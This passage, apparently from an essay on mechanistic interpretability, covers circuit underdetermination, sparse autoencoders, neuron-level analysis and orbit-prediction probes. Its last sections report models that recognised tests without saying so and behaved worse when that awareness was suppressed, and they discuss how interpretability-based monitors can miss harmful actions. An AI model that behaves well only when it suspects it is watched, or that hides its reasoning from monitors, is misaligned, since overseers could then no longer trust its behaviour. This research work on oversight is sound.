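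The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, which are smaller parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. On average, they could label the neurons in each circuit as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps. A match counted only if swapping activity between runs changed the answer exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they had 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

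This is underdetermination again, but now the observations include the inside of the machine and the effects of changing it. The problem may be unusually bad in such a simple task, because two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so few cases could refute an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to do several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But when they increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Large language models do far more tasks and have far more neurons, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect is stronger at that scale.

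Some of these explanations also pass because the test for circuits is weak. It shows what a piece of the network can do alone, not what it does in the whole network. Similarly, two people in an office may both be able to run the payroll, although only one does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason to leave the other neurons out of an explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

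Changing the activity can mislead researchers too. An edit may push the network into a state it would never reach by itself and activate connections that normally do nothing. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about one such method. Its critics thought it could misrepresent the mechanism, and its defenders replied that it still helped people predict and control the network. Both sides can be right, because people can control a network's behaviour without a correct account of how it normally works.

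Matching a network to an algorithm also requires a rule for translating the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. Most researchers use a linear rule, which calculates each step from weighted sums of the neurons' activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if the rule can be as complicated as we like. They even obtained perfect matches with untrained language models that couldn't do the task, because a complicated enough rule can do the task itself.

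The proof doesn't discredit matches that use simple rules. One reason to prefer linear rules is that each layer of a network typically begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information stored linearly. But a network might store some information in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction to linear rules, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a better match. We therefore need an assumption about how networks store information before we can test whether a network contains a given part.

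### Whether a network has its own list of parts

Researchers can have a program look for the parts instead of proposing them in advance. At any point in a network, the activity is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary it has learned. Training rewards it for accuracy and for using few patterns at a time. Ideally, each pattern has a single meaning, such as "Albert Einstein".

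Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true parts, in a unique and complete list whose items could not be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The smallest had 768 patterns and the largest had 98,304.

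The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 patterns in the second-smallest one, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of those 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". When this phrase appeared, the smallest dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the second-smallest dictionary's error.

Larger dictionaries contained patterns that could be divided. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to break up the 49,152 patterns in one dictionary. It divided the pattern for "Albert Einstein" into scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the original pattern from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original patterns, so they weren't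 a complete list of smaller parts either.

Large dictionaries probably contain such combinations because training rewards describing each input with few patterns. Suppose a network recognises three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two patterns from a dictionary of six, one for each colour and shape, but only one from a dictionary of nine, one for each combination. Training will therefore favour the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The list of parts then depends partly on the researchers' choices, much as the number of factors found in a set of test scores depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep.

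Leask and colleagues studied only two models and didn't test the largest dictionaries. They are unsure whether a unique list exists and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), teams that mapped the same model in this way also got different results. A pattern that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text.

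Cammarata thinks researchers gave up too early on a simpler candidate, the individual neuron. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activity were counted separately. About another 7 per cent had two related jobs. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that these figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a response has to be before we ignore it.

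If Cammarata is right, networks may have fairly distinct parts, but this doesn't mean we could have listed them beforehand. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". We can understand what it does after watching it develop, but nobody would have predicted that a language model would contain it. The parts also change with the size of the network. A small image-recognition network may have one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds.

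Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) provides evidence that steering a model through its neurons can have the intended effects. They chose neurons based on which text activated them and what they contributed to the output, then used those contributions to steer the model. This worked about as well as methods that need special training. But we can't always control a model by changing a pattern we can read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work in which a pattern's connections to later parts of the network predicted whether changing it would affect behaviour.

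Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of those they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a low score on a test of that knowledge wouldn't show which had happened. They think each fact is spread across many neurons, so deleting one neuron probably wouldn't remove it.

Researchers have also proposed dividing up a network's weights instead of its activity. Goodfire developed one such method in 2026 because neurons and whole layers don't always correspond to single computations. It found about 10,000 pieces in a small language model, and these often respond to recognisable kinds of text. Patterns of activity, neurons and pieces of the weights are three different lists of parts for the same kind of network. All three may be useful, just as physicists can describe the same motion in terms of forces or energy.

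### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A network can also do a task well without the part that an expert would expect. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. A physicist would use Newton's law, according to which the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

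The paper tests for such a law with an "inductive bias probe", in which researchers train the network a little further on many small sets of new examples and see how it generalises from them. If the network had learned Newton's law, a few examples of forces should have helped it predict others correctly. Instead, its predictions fitted strange formulas that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

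We can predict orbits without knowing the forces involved. A planet that moves one degree a day around a circle will have moved 30 degrees after 30 days, whatever is pulling on it. Doubling the mass of a small planet would double the force on it but leave its orbit practically the same. Training a network only to predict positions therefore does little to make it keep track of the force.

This result is compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues that sufficiently capable agents contain world models. A huge table of where every planet will be tomorrow, given its position and speed today, could count as a world model in their sense without containing any law. Their theorem also doesn't apply to the orbit network, which takes no actions and pursues no goals.

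Suppose instead that an agent pilots a spacecraft and succeeds at a wide range of long journeys through one solar system. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, the agent must have accurate information about how the craft will move after its engines fire. It could store this information as a separate rule of thumb for the space around each planet. Those rules would fail in a new solar system, whereas an agent that had learned Newton's law of gravity would mainly need to find out the new masses. Both agents are capable in the first solar system, so we can't use the theorem to determine which one we have.

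The paper reports a similar result for Othello, where networks that had to reconstruct the board often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This is compatible with the earlier success in editing a network's record of the board, because a network may contain information about every disc but generalise to new tasks mainly from the information that affects the next move.

A network that fails this test may still contain some trace of the law, because the extra training may not have drawn on everything the network had already learned. A student who knows Newton's law may likewise not think to use it in an unfamiliar problem. The test is better at predicting how the network will handle a new task than at detecting everything it has learned.

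### Useful descriptions that do not fully match

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to divide models into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, but translating some of its internal activity into text had gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

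*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model produces the text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the text has to carry information about the activity.

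But the text doesn't have to be true. The two copies could in principle use "Tuesday" for activity about France and still reconstruct the activity perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor can use this to recognize that the model might behave differently outside the test, without knowing which parts of the model produced the belief.

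A rough description can be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda, discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers compared the model's average internal activity on different kinds of text to find a direction that they could use to suppress this awareness. They did this without a full account of how Claude recognises a test. The model then behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. But a difference between averages can also include other differences between the texts, such as a formal style, so the researchers may have changed more than one part.

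Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The monitor is useful because people can check about 10,000 actions far more easily than a million, but it still misses ten harmful actions. Such a monitor mostly needs only one of the four uses of a description, prediction in familiar conditions. If the model later starts to represent harmful plans differently, the monitor could miss many more harmful actions.

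Lindsey expects tools for examining the inside of models to become more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. Translating a model's internal activity into text may help. But if a future system relies on a distinction for which people have no word, the translation might substitute the nearest familiar idea, and an auditor might not notice that anything was missing.
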